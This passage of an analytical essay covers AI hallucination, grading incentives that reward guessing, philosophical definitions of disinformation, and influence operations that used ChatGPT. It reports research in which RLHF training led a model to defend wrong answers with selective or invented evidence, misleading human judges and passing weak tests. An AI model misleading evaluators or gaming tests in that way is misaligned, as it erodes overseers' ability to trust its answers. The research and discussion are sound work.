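Rare facts aren't the only cause of errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in ten separate trials, though the correct answer is one. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as letters, and a related model that spells words out before answering counts letters reliably. Models also repeat mistakes from their training text, and a bound on errors about rare facts doesn't cover these.

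### Why tests reward guessing

Developers train models further after the first stage, partly to make them more truthful, but hallucinations survive. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On these tests, guessing an unknown birthday improves a model's expected score, because the guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

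On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini declined to answer 1 per cent of the questions, got 24 per cent right and got 75 per cent wrong. OpenAI's later gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 per cent, got 22 per cent right and got 26 per cent wrong. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold, *t*, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its average score from answering is

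*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive exactly when *p* exceeds *t*, so a model gains by answering only if its confidence is above the stated threshold.

At a threshold of 0.75, the deduction for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 points, but its formula gives 3.) On average, a model that is 60 per cent confident will gain 0.6 points from being right and lose 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points from being wrong. Answering therefore scores −0.6, and the model would do better to say "I don't know". If wrong answers lost no points, the same guess would score +0.6.

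| Threshold *t* | Deduction for a wrong answer | Average score at 60% confidence | Average score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Some school examinations have long deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the main, widely reported tests of language models to do the same, and to state the deduction in the question so that a model can adjust to it. They favour this over adding more specialised tests of hallucination.

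The arithmetic shows what a model should do to score well, but it doesn't show that developers' pursuit of high scores caused the guessing. Kalai and colleagues write that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The incentive to guess is real, but the two OpenAI models suggest that a developer can resist it and cut wrong answers sharply, with little loss of accuracy, while the old tests are still in place.

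Liu and colleagues object that better calibration solves only part of the problem. If a well-calibrated agent's picture of a web page is missing a button it needs to make a payment, the agent may say it doesn't know how to proceed. This avoids a hallucination, but the payment still doesn't go through.

### Error rates in 2026

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, reports a hallucination rate that is easy to misread. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) explains that the rate is the share of wrong answers, as opposed to admissions of ignorance, among the questions a model failed to get right. In June 2026 the rate was 94 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 48 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 28 per cent for the open model GLM-5.2. A model with a rate of 86 per cent that got half the questions right would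 give wrong answers to 43 per cent of all questions.

The best hallucination rate was far lower in November than in June. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate of any model that answered at least 45 per cent of the questions correctly. Without that minimum, a model could score zero by never answering. The November figure comes from version 1.1 of the test, so it may not be exactly comparable with the June figures, but a change in the questions seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

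Models still make mistakes on easy questions too. Humanity's First Exam, a test from Google DeepMind, measures how consistently models answer easy questions correctly. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the top score in early December was 92.4 per cent.

Lower error rates don't necessarily mean fewer harmful errors, because people also use the models more. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had listed 1,598 US court cases involving citations made up by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. Some of that increase may come from people looking harder for such cases.

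### Bullshit and confabulation

In 2024 philosophers at the University of Glasgow proposed replacing the term "hallucination" with "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of the word. A bullshitter in this sense is indifferent to the truth, whereas a liar cares what it is and tries to hide it. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* summarises their argument that chatbots are indifferent to truth, much like a student bluffing through a seminar, because they merely predict the next word from patterns in their training data.

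The Glasgow philosophers think "hallucination" is a bad metaphor because it implies that the system normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. Policymakers who accept this may expect that connecting a chatbot to good sources will solve the problem. The philosophers distinguish *soft* bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth, from *hard* bullshit, where the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about his or her aims. They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind. Whether it also produces the hard kind depends on whether it has intentions.

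The charge covers everything a chatbot writes, including what is true. If next-word prediction makes an output bullshit, then "Paris is the capital of France" is bullshit too, and so is a chatbot's correct report of a flaw in someone's argument. The Glasgow philosophers may intend this, since they are describing a process. But a developer who needs to know how often a model is wrong can't use a word that applies equally to its right answers.

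Another philosopher accepted much of the charge but changed the definition so that a model doesn't need attitudes to bullshit. On this account, a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without anything having assessed the answer for truth. In October 2023, the philosopher asked ChatGPT about the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. Its answer included a date, a garden party and photographers. A month later, its answer to the same question was that no such incident was on record. If the developer had added a step that checks answers against outside sources, the model had stopped bullshitting, even if the check sometimes missed errors. The label would then apply to some systems and not others, which makes it more useful, though it still doesn't identify false answers.

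Times Higher Education also published a more hostile reply, which argues that the charge misunderstands both the technology and Frankfurt, whose project was moral. The reply has a point about the technology, since a model's internal activations contain some information about whether its answer is correct. That doesn't show that the model cares about truth, but it's unclear what would show that about a machine.

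"Confabulation" is a milder alternative. Doctors use it for false stories that patients tell to fill gaps in their memory, often after brain damage, without meaning to deceive anyone. It avoids the suggestion of faulty perception and suits an invented birthday very well, but it suits the miscounted letters in "DEEPSEEK" less well because no memory is missing there. Kim and colleagues use it for only one of their two kinds of error, for much the same reason. They also cite a study in which about 40 per cent of researchers preferred "fabrication", but people who fabricate evidence usually do it on purpose. "Hallucination" has survived mainly because most people already use it, and it at least doesn't imply an intention to deceive.

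### Hallucination as a kind of misinformation

Shao, writing for scholars of communication, defines misinformation as any content that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever its cause. False hallucinations clearly fit this definition, but Shao argues that they are a distinct kind that needs its own theories and remedies, because existing research attributes human misinformation to biased thinking, motivated reasoning or attempts to deceive, and none of these causes a model's errors.

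Shao traces hallucinations to flawed training data, an opaque training process, and checks that fail to catch subtle errors. An error reaches the public when the gaps in all three layers line up, like the holes in slices of Swiss cheese. Users contribute too, since a vague or contradictory prompt makes errors more likely. Shao therefore places inaccuracies on a ring according to how much human agency they involve. Deliberate deception is on the side where people have the most control. Hallucinations are on the opposite side, where people start the process but nobody chooses the particular falsehood.

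The essay isn't entirely consistent about how hallucination relates to misinformation. It begins by calling hallucinations a distinct form of misinformation, which fits Shao's broad definition. But it ends by calling them "technically and conceptually different from misinformation", which makes sense only if "misinformation" there means the human kind.

Shao's best argument is that fact-checkers and campaigns against misinformation often assume someone is trying to persuade an audience, while a hallucination has no author to confront and no agenda to expose. It may also appear in a private conversation that no fact-checker will see. But some false statements, such as a misprint in a timetable, can be corrected without an author to confront. Once a user copies a hallucination into an article, it spreads like any other mistake, so the usual remedies for misinformation apply again.

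A weaker argument is that hallucinations will persist as long as models predict the next word. Kalai and colleagues agree that training a model to match a body of text produces errors, but they deny that hallucinations are inevitable in the finished system. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Such a program would be very limited, but it is enough to disprove that hallucinations are inevitable. Shao also suggests that a fluent, authoritative tone makes hallucinations especially persuasive, but concedes that this still needs testing.

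### A true fabrication, an outdated answer and microscopic bees

Suppose a student asks a model for a source, and the model combines a plausible author, title and journal. An article by that author with that title happens to exist. The reference is true, so it passes any test that checks answers against the facts. Kim and colleagues would record no hallucination and would not apply their re-elicitation test, which they use only on wrong answers. The grading rule of Kalai and colleagues would give the guess a full point. Only the standard from research on summaries, which requires that something support the statement, would flag the reference.

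That standard seems right here. The student was lucky, and the next reference the model makes up will probably not exist. An evaluator could reveal the problem by running the re-elicitation test on correct answers too. A model that recalls the article should name it again when the wording changes, while one that guessed will probably name a different article. This is a good reason to keep "unsupported" in the definition of hallucination, even though it means some hallucinations are true and so can't be misinformation.

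Suppose a company replaced its chief executive last month, and a model whose training text ended a year ago names the previous one. The answer agrees with the training text but is false. Liu and colleagues recommend that evaluators use a dated reference, such as a copy of Wikipedia from a particular day, so the verdict depends on the date they choose. Kim and colleagues mention missing recent information as a cause of confabulation, since no rewording can recover a fact the model never received.

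"Confabulation" is an odd word for an outdated answer, because the model is repeating something that used to be true. The answer still counts as a hallucination if the model presents it as current, since the user forms a false belief that nobody intended. The same answer would have been correct if the model had added "as of last year". Giving a date or searching the web can therefore prevent this error, but better memory or more caution about rare facts would not.

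In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, which places a machine-written summary above ordinary search results, cited an April Fools' story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Shao uses this as the leading example of hallucination, but it is an unusual one because the falsehood was already in the source. The summary was faithful to the page it cited, even though the claim was plainly false. Under the unified definition, a test that let retrieved pages override the model's general knowledge would treat the claim as true, which is a good argument against applying that rule to the open web.

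Kalai and colleagues would call this sort of error "garbage in, garbage out". Google's system treated a joke in one of its sources as a real answer, so giving it more sources wouldn't necessarily help. It needed to detect the joke, whereas a model that invents a birthday needs to detect that it lacks the answer.

The bee story also complicates the idea that nobody intended the falsehood, because whoever wrote it knew it was untrue and may have hoped to fool a few readers briefly. But nobody meant a search engine to present it as fact, so it still seems fair to call the summary a hallucination. If a hoaxer had published the same story to get search tools to repeat it, Google's summary could have been identical, but someone would have intended the summary's readers to believe it.

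## Whether disinformation requires an intention to mislead

A hoaxer who plants a false story so that search tools will repeat it is spreading disinformation on almost any definition. The hoaxer knows the story is false, wants readers to believe it and publishes something likely to fool them, and philosophers have based different definitions on each of these facts. The definitions give different results for a language model, which can produce equally convincing text although it is unclear whether it knows or wants anything.

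Don Fallis (2015), in *What Is Disinformation?*, tests definitions of disinformation by looking for counterexamples. A definition is too broad if it includes things that competent speakers wouldn't call disinformation, and too narrow if it excludes things that they would. He assumes that disinformation is likely to create false beliefs and that, unlike with an honest mistake, this is not accidental. Most of the disagreement is about why it is not accidental. He expects the answer to be useful in practice, because the signs of lying probably differ from the signs of not knowing the subject.

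### Known falsehoods and lies

In 2005 the philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed defining disinformation as false content whose source knows it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* gives the example of a driver who falsely blames a flat battery on a forgetful husband. This definition rightly excludes the Chicago Tribune's headline "Dewey Defeats Truman", because the editors believed it.

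But people often say things they know to be false without misleading anybody. Fallis mentions jokes, sarcasm and road maps, whose makers draw roads too wide because roads drawn to scale would be too narrow to see. The satirical newspaper The Onion once reported that Al Gore had put his infant son in a rocket to escape a dying planet. Its editors knew this was false, but they weren't trying to fool anyone. Floridi's definition would also count every short story a novelist writes with a language model as disinformation.

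One way to repair the definition is to require that the source intend to mislead. James Fetzer's *Disinformation* (2004) compares disinformation with lying and says that disinformation, unlike misinformation, has an agenda. Fallis replies with a case in which the police ask where your friend is hiding. You think he is with his cousins, so you say he is in the cemetery to mislead the police. He has in fact moved to the cemetery without telling you. You have lied, but the police now have a true belief, so Fallis concludes that a lie need not be disinformation.

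The case comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", in which Fascist guards arrest the friend as a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) explains that the most widely accepted definition of lying requires only that speakers believe their statement to be false. Fetzer, however, defines lies as assertions that *are* false, so the cemetery case doesn't refute his definition as he words it. Fallis's other objection is stronger: people tell lies in words, but disinformation can also be an image. During the 2004 US presidential campaign, a doctored photograph circulated that showed John Kerry sharing a stage with Jane Fonda at an anti-war rally, and it was clearly disinformation.

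Floridi's later definition, from 2011, is roughly that disinformation is false content, in words or pictures, that someone deliberately conveys to make people think it is true. This is close to dictionary definitions, and it correctly classifies the cases of the hoaxer, the joke and the photograph. It still requires both falsity and an intention to mislead, and there are counterexamples to each requirement.

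### Misleading truths

A person can mislead someone by saying something true. When pursuers who did not recognise Saint Athanasius asked him where the traitor Athanasius was, he said, "Not far away," and they went on looking. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from two linguists, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him last night.

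Both answers work because listeners assume that a reply is relevant to their question. John infers "no" because news of an illness would not otherwise answer his question. Philosophers use the term *implicature* for what a remark suggests but does not state. On the usual definition, Mary has not lied, because she believes what she said, though some philosophers count any statement intended to deceive as a lie.

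Fallis calls such cases true disinformation. His examples include a television commercial that showed Black Flag Roach Killer beating a rival product, without mentioning that the cockroaches came from a strain resistant to the rival's poison. The accurate but misleading summary of Anna Berg's career would be another example if her rival had asked a model to leave out the sober years. Fallis suspects that misleading truths may be more common than outright falsehoods, because they carry less stigma and make it harder to prove that anyone meant to deceive. A definition of disinformation that requires falsity would exclude all of these cases.

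Without the requirement, one can no longer identify disinformation by checking sentences against the facts, because whether a true statement misleads depends on what its audience already believes and expects. A doctor and a patient, for example, may draw opposite conclusions from the same accurate list of side effects. Fallis suggests asking whether a reasonable person would be misled, as US regulators do with advertisements. He notes that American courts have usually found an advertisement deceptive if it conveys a false claim to at least 15 per cent of its target audience.

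### A function of misleading

Some educators built a website that advertised a town in Minnesota as a tropical paradise, to teach people to recognise false information online. The site had to be believable, since an obvious fake would have taught nothing, but they didn't want anyone to believe it. Fallis calls this side-effect disinformation. A researcher who invents a disease and posts about it online to see whether chatbots will repeat the claims would be in a similar position.

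In 2009 he had tried to cover such cases by counting as disinformation any misleading content whose source foresees that it will mislead. That definition included stories in The Onion, whose editors know that some people take them seriously. Iran's state news agency, for example, once reported an opinion poll invented by The Onion as real. He therefore dropped foresight and required that the source intend the content to *be misleading*, which is true of the fake website but not of satire.

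Even this weaker intention is missing in some animals. Many species give alarm calls when a predator is near, but about 10 to 15 per cent of the calls are false. After a false call, the other animals run away and the caller eats the food they leave behind. A squirrel presumably has no idea that other squirrels can hold false beliefs, so it can't intend to produce one. But its call doesn't mislead them by accident, because getting the food reinforces the habit. Fallis thinks many conspiracy theories spread in a similar way. The people who repeat them are often sincere, but websites that publish them gain readers who find them convincing.

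The philosopher Brian Skyrms defined deceptive signals as those that systematically benefit the sender and harm the receiver. That definition leaves out a kind lie such as "You look great!", which doesn't harm the receiver, and the lies that patients tell doctors about their diet, which may harm the patients themselves.

Fallis combines the two ideas by proposing that disinformation is misleading information that has the *function* of misleading. A chair has the function of supporting a sitter because someone designed it for that, and a heart has the function of pumping blood because it evolved to do so. Similarly, a forged document has the function of misleading because someone designed it to mislead. A false alarm call can have that function without any intention to mislead, because the caller's success in misleading others has kept the habit going.

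A text's function depends on its history, so one of two identical texts can be disinformation while the other isn't, just as a perfect copy of *The Starry Night* is not a Van Gogh. A text can also become disinformation later. This would happen to an Onion story if its editors seriously defended it as fact, and Fallis thinks it can also happen if a source sees that people have been misled and doesn't take the chance to correct them.

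Floridi answered an earlier version of these counterexamples by saying that he didn't need that much precision, just as someone buying steel rails to join two cities needs to know the distance in metres, not centimetres. Fallis replied that misleading pictures and misleading truths are common and dangerous, which seems right. (The two also disagree about whether false content can be information at all. Søe, in *A Floridian dilemma. Semantic information and truth*, concludes that this dispute is merely verbal.) Fallis concedes that design and reinforcement may be two separate things under one name. But they have enough in common for his purpose, since in both cases the content exists, or persists, because it misleads.

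Some researchers already define deception by language models without requiring intention. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) uses a functional account from the study of animal behaviour, in which deception is a misrepresentation that can change what the recipient does, typically to the deceiver's benefit. The paper leaves out intention because researchers haven't settled whether that concept is useful for language models.

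### Simion's argument from a black-box AI

Mona Simion argues that even a function is too much to require. In *Knowledge and Disinformation*, a book chapter that develops an argument she first published in 2023, she describes an AI whose workings nobody can inspect. Her argument runs as follows:

1. The AI learns to spread false claims about COVID vaccines systematically, although its designer never intended this.
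2. The claims have no misleading function, because nobody designed the AI to make them and neither it nor any user benefits from them.
3. The claims are disinformation all the same.
4. Disinformation therefore requires neither an intention nor a function to mislead.

The first premise is easy to accept for the designer. But the argument works only if no one, including the AI, intended to mislead. If the AI spread the claims because it wanted people to believe them, the example would show only that the intention need not be human.

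The second premise is harder to accept because the AI learned to behave this way, so something must have favoured the behaviour. Suppose its operator had set it to maximise shares, and people shared the false claims because they believed them. The claims would then persist because they mislead, like the squirrel's false alarms, and Fallis's definition would cover them. Suppose instead that the AI's training text contained many false claims about vaccines, and it repeats them because they were common. The claims would then not have the function of misleading, but the AI would resemble a printing press with an error on one of its plates, and it is much less obvious that it produces anything worse than misinformation.

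Simion thinks a narrow concept of disinformation is dangerous when machines can spread falsehoods that no programmer intended. This is a good reason to take such output seriously, but not to call it disinformation. Health authorities fight epidemics that nobody started on purpose without needing to call them attacks. El Mawas similarly points out that if the worry is the erosion of truth, it makes little difference whether the word "disinformation" applies. Rambod, Samadi and Eslami, in *Disinformation as weaponised ignorance* (2026), prefer to call the AI's output "epistemic pollution". They would respond by holding platforms accountable and cleaning up the information environment, and would reserve sanctions for people who exploit others' ignorance.

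Simion answers this reply with her example of a journalist who accurately reports even slight scientific disagreements. The journalist is sincere, but villagers who watch the reports hesitate to believe experts who say that vaccines are safe. Simion defines misinformation as false content, and since the reports are true, she concludes that they must be disinformation. But "misinformation" can also be used more broadly to include misleading content, and in that sense the reports are misinformation. The example shows that content can do harm without being false, as Athanasius's answer had already shown, but not that someone can spread disinformation without intending to mislead.

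She adds sincere conspiracy theorists as a third case, and *On Conceptual Disinformation* (Simion and Kelp 2026) repeats it alongside the black-box AI. Fallis had already used sincere conspiracy theorists to show how content can have a misleading function that its spreaders don't intend. The case would count against him only if the theory spread even though nobody gained from people believing it. A lone believer who writes to a few relatives might meet this condition, but he isn't the typical conspiracy theorist who makes the example persuasive.

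### Disinformation as whatever produces ignorance

Simion defines disinformation as any content with "a disposition to generate or increase ignorance" in its context, under normal conditions. Content can do this by causing false beliefs, but also by giving people misleading reasons for doubt, which can take away knowledge they already have or keep them from acquiring it. El Mawas gives the example of scientists, backed by the tobacco industry, who cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. It was enough for them that people remained unsure, even if no one believed that cigarettes were safe. Fallis considers a similar change to his own definition, to include content that prevents true beliefs.

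More formally, content *r* is disinformation about a true proposition *p*, for a given audience, if

Pr(*p* | *r*) < Pr(*p*)

where the probabilities measure how strongly the audience's evidence supports *p*. If the villagers' evidence made it 95 per cent probable that a vaccine was safe, and the journalist's report lowered that to 80 per cent, the report was disinformation for them. It might not be for a group of doctors, who know how little the disagreement matters.

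In *The inseparable link between disinformation and attitudes*, Ausili (2025) objects that Simion's definition of disinformation is too broad because it ignores the intentions of the people who create and spread content. Rambod and colleagues illustrate this with experiments in which some sceptical parents became more convinced that vaccines cause autism after reading accurate information about vaccine safety. They argue that Simion would have to call this accurate information disinformation.

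This objection probably fails because the probabilities in her definition concern what the evidence supports, not how confident people feel. Accurate safety data give parents better evidence that vaccines are safe, even if some parents become less convinced. People who reason that way also may not be in "normal conditions".

Honest mistakes are a bigger problem for Simion's definition. The headline "Dewey Defeats Truman" fits it because it was disposed to give readers a false belief, and so does a misprint in a railway timetable. Rambod and colleagues raise a similar case, in which careful expert advice from early in an epidemic misleads people who come across it after better data have appeared. Simion accepts that people can disinform others without being to blame. That is consistent, but "disinformation" then no longer separates honest errors from deliberate campaigns, which is the main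 thing most people want from the word.

Rambod and colleagues respond that disinformation must tend to produce ignorance, and must do so as part of a misleading function. This definition classifies the newspaper and the tobacco campaign correctly. It also requires them, like Fallis, to explain when a machine's output has such a function.

### Intentions belong to acts

El Mawas thinks much of this dispute comes from using one word for both content and the act of communicating it. Content is what a sentence or picture conveys and has no intention of its own, but people often communicate with an intention. He proposes that misinformation, as content, is whatever has a high capacity in its context to lead a particular audience away from the truth. Spreading such content in order to mislead is the *activity* of disinformation, and spreading it without that aim is the activity of misinformation.

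El Mawas asks what to say about a grandfather who shares a TikTok video about vaccine side effects, unaware that its makers designed it to mislead. If disinformation is a kind of content, the video seems to be both disinformation, because its makers meant to mislead, and misinformation, because the grandfather didn't. On El Mawas's account, the content is the same and only the activity differs. The village journalist misinforms people with truths. The black-box AI produces misinformation as content, which people can identify and counter without first establishing what anyone intended.

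El Mawas also rejects the Council of Europe report's definition of disinformation, which requires an intent to harm. The report's examples include a fraudulent article that said Saudi Arabia was funding Emmanuel Macron's 2017 presidential campaign. El Mawas argues that its source may have wanted to help Marine Le Pen, or to save France from a bad president, in which case the harm to Macron was "strictly accidental". This seems wrong, because the article could help Le Pen only by damaging Macron, and someone who harms one person in order to help another still intends the harm.

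His other arguments are better. Political leaders who tell a "noble lie" to keep the peace and opponents of vaccination who spread falsehoods to protect people may not wish anyone harm. People who spread falsehoods may also disagree with their critics about what counts as harm. And observers can seldom be confident of anyone's intentions. That difficulty applies equally to an intention to mislead, but El Mawas can at least limit it to questions about the activity.

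El Mawas recommends "misinformation" as the word for content but later allows false content to be called "disinformation" as well. This is awkward because the AI's false vaccine claims would then be disinformation even though nobody was engaged in disinformation. It would be clearer to use "disinformation" only for the activity.

### A fabricated answer under each definition

Whether the hallucinated version of the claim about Anna Berg's addiction counts as disinformation depends on which definition is used. The hiring manager believes the claim, but nobody asked the model to deceive anyone.

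| Disinformation is … | Is the invented claim disinformation? |
|---|---|
| false content that its source knows to be false | No, unless the model in some sense registers that the claim is false |
| something like a lie | No, because there is no intention to mislead |
| misleading content with the function of misleading | Only if the model's history gave such claims that function |
| content disposed to produce ignorance | Yes |
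| content disposed to produce ignorance, with a misleading function | No, according to Rambod and colleagues, unless it is part of a human campaign |
| the activity of spreading misleading content in order to mislead | No, though the content is misinformation |

Simion's definition is the only one in the table that plainly counts hallucinations as disinformation, and it includes every believable one. It would therefore remove the distinction between hallucination and disinformation. Most of the other definitions keep the distinction by requiring an intention to mislead. Under Fallis's definition, whether a hallucination is disinformation depends on how the developer trained the model.

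### Whether training could give hallucinations a misleading function

Fallis wrote seven years before ChatGPT appeared and doesn't discuss how developers train models, so what follows is an inference from his definition. On his view, what matters is whether wrong answers persist because they mislead people. He notes that The Onion also gains readers by publishing falsehoods, but those readers come because they find the stories funny, so the falsehoods don't have the function of misleading people.

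Most causes of hallucination, like The Onion's satire, produce falsehoods without depending on anyone being misled. A model that has only learned to predict text will invent birthdays whether or not anybody believes them. Tests that reward guessing don't make these inventions disinformation, because a guess earns its point by matching the answer key, and wrong guesses don't have to convince anyone.

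When a model is trained on human approval, by contrast, the reinforcement can depend on somebody's false belief, as it does with the squirrel. Developers commonly collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the second. If people approve of a wrong answer because it convinced them, training makes similar answers more likely.

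Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that a model can learn to mislead people without anyone intending it. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with ordinary sources of human judgements, to train a small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer. In one version, training raised the share of answers that people approved by 9.4 percentage points but barely improved accuracy. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers that people accepted rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent. The trained model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

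By Fallis's standard, those wrong answers look a lot like disinformation, although they are also hallucinations in the sense that nobody intended the falsehoods. False alarm calls bring a reward of their own even though most alarm calls are genuine. Similarly, wrong answers may be rewarded even if people mostly approve of confident answers because they are right. Wen and colleagues' result suggests that they are, since approval rose much more than accuracy did.

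Two doubts remain. First, it is unclear whether a model benefits from anything. But Fallis allows that reinforcement may be enough even when the source gains nothing, and training does reinforce a model's behaviour. Second, the model was rewarded by a program that imitated human judgements, not by the people it misled. This matters more in Wen and colleagues' second experiment, on computer programs, where the reward came from passing two simple tests. People accepted more of the wrong programs after the training, but no person's false belief had played a direct part in it. In that case it seems more accurate to say that the model learned to pass weak tests, and that this happened to fool people as well.

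Rambod and colleagues hold that a language model's output has no misleading function outside a human campaign, because nothing ties it to human malice or to any human advantage "beyond general aims such as efficiency or engagement". But the conspiracy websites whose content Fallis counts as disinformation also gain engagement from it. If people keep using a chatbot because its wrong answers convince them, it is hard to see why the company's gain should be treated differently.

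Readers cannot tell from a single answer whether a model intends to mislead or has the function of misleading. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to say it will trade on inside information, and another to decide whether to say it will admit this to the user. With fair coins, one run in four announces a plan to cheat and conceal it. The paper calls this result functionally deceptive, meaning that it has the effect of deception, but no mechanism in the system is aimed at deceiving anyone. The system has no misleading function in Fallis's sense either, since nobody designed it to mislead and it has not persisted because it misled people. Likewise, the invented claim about Anna could be disinformation when one model makes it and an error when another does.

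A hallucination might also acquire the function of misleading people after training, if the developer knowingly leaves it uncorrected. If a company learns that employers keep reading in its model's output about an illness Anna never had, and could correct this but doesn't, then on Fallis's account the next employer is no longer misled by accident.

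## People who mislead through a language model

Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media app, was never available in Ukraine, but a reader might come across a sentence from a language model falsely saying that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, banned it. Any of three people could be responsible. A user could ask a model to write posts making the claim and publish them under false names. An operator, meaning someone who runs a product built on the model, could add the claim to the instructions the model receives before every conversation. An outsider with no access to the model could put the claim on websites where the model will find it. The sentence would be the same in each case, so investigators have to check the user's account, the operator's records or the pages the model drew on.

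### A Russian operation in Latin America

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one originating in Russia and one in Iran. The Russian operation, which OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls "Dark Clark", worked mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators ran a "Social Research Center", which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region. They hired local people who apparently did real research without knowing who employed them. The operators also had ChatGPT write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of these circulated online, and at least a few of the false claims spread far enough that fact-checkers and officials rebutted them.

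According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In one case they claimed to have emailed schools in Peru in May 2026, posing as Lima's education directorate. The email told them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

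OpenAI rates the reach of such operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6, and put this one at 5. It was the first at that level among the 30 covert operations OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years. The scale measures how far messages travel, for instance from one platform to several and then into the news, not how many people believe them. OpenAI also warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Their internal reports are therefore good evidence of their aims but weak evidence of their results.

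The Iranian group used ChatGPT to polish articles about the US-Iran conflict and to pitch them to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found nearly 100 such articles at about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers, and rated this work 4. The same group's batches of social media comments drew few likes or replies, and OpenAI rated them 2. The model presumably wrote the comments about as fluently as it polished the articles, but the articles also had editors willing to publish them.

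In several of these operations, the operators lie mainly about who they are. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably in China, that produced comments and comic strips blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. The operators took their material from a legitimate regional newspaper, linked to real news stories and posed as Americans. Data centres may well raise bills, so a definition of disinformation that requires false content might not cover these posts. They fit Fallis's broader definition because the operators meant readers to mistake them for complaints from fellow citizens. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity.

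Some caution is warranted here because OpenAI needs data centres itself, and only it can see the prompts and work reports that reveal the operators' purpose. Outsiders can check the evidence more easily when it is on the public web. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a supposed community of experts, the International Burke Institute, which ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that favoured Russia. OpenAI sampled 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One paper on migration appeared under the name of an Australian professor of food science. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the institute replied with a heated statement that did not address UNICEF's denial that it was a partner.

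### Requests that reveal no purpose

A single request would have revealed very little of this. Suppose someone asks a model for ten short complaints about electricity bills, in the voices of different Americans. The request could come from the Chinese operation, a novelist, a teacher preparing a class on propaganda, or a campaigner practising answers to critics. Similarly, a comedian might ask for a satirical news report in which Zelensky bans Truth Social out of spite, and a propagandist could ask for the same report and publish it as news.

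OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the users of a few accounts, probably in China, who asked ChatGPT to draft emails inviting American officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. OpenAI concedes that the requests sometimes looked like ordinary recruitment. Only the combination of several details made it suspicious. The supposed employer was in Hong Kong, but the users wrote in the simplified characters of mainland China. They also wanted each email to flatter its recipient, stay vague about the work and move the conversation quickly to a video call. OpenAI inferred only a "possible intention" to recruit people for a foreign power, and it could not tell whether anyone had sent the emails.

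Users occasionally tell the model why they want to mislead people. In another case from the same report, a user probably based in Russia wrote an article arguing that Angola's president deserved the Nobel Peace Prize, and told ChatGPT that the aim was to antagonise Donald Trump's team. Many of this operation's articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found the name on 53 articles but no credible evidence that the man exists. The user sometimes asked for text without em-dashes to make it look less machine-written. That suggests concealment, though many honest people make the same request.

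In a report the previous year, OpenAI (2025) described its approach as looking for patterns of behaviour rather than judging isolated exchanges. A rule that judges each request by its wording misses any misuse that the wording doesn't reveal. ChatGPT refused when the accounts behind the data centre campaign asked for insults aimed at the Chinese dissident Li Ying, but it wrote their posts about electricity. A model that refused those posts too would have to refuse the novelist and the teacher. Asking users what the text is for wouldn't help much, because a propagandist can say it is satire.

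This supports El Mawas's view that disinformation is something people do with content. On that view, a model that drafts a fake official letter writes the same thing for a media studies class as for a forger, and the disinformation begins when the forger sends it.

### The change to Grok's instructions

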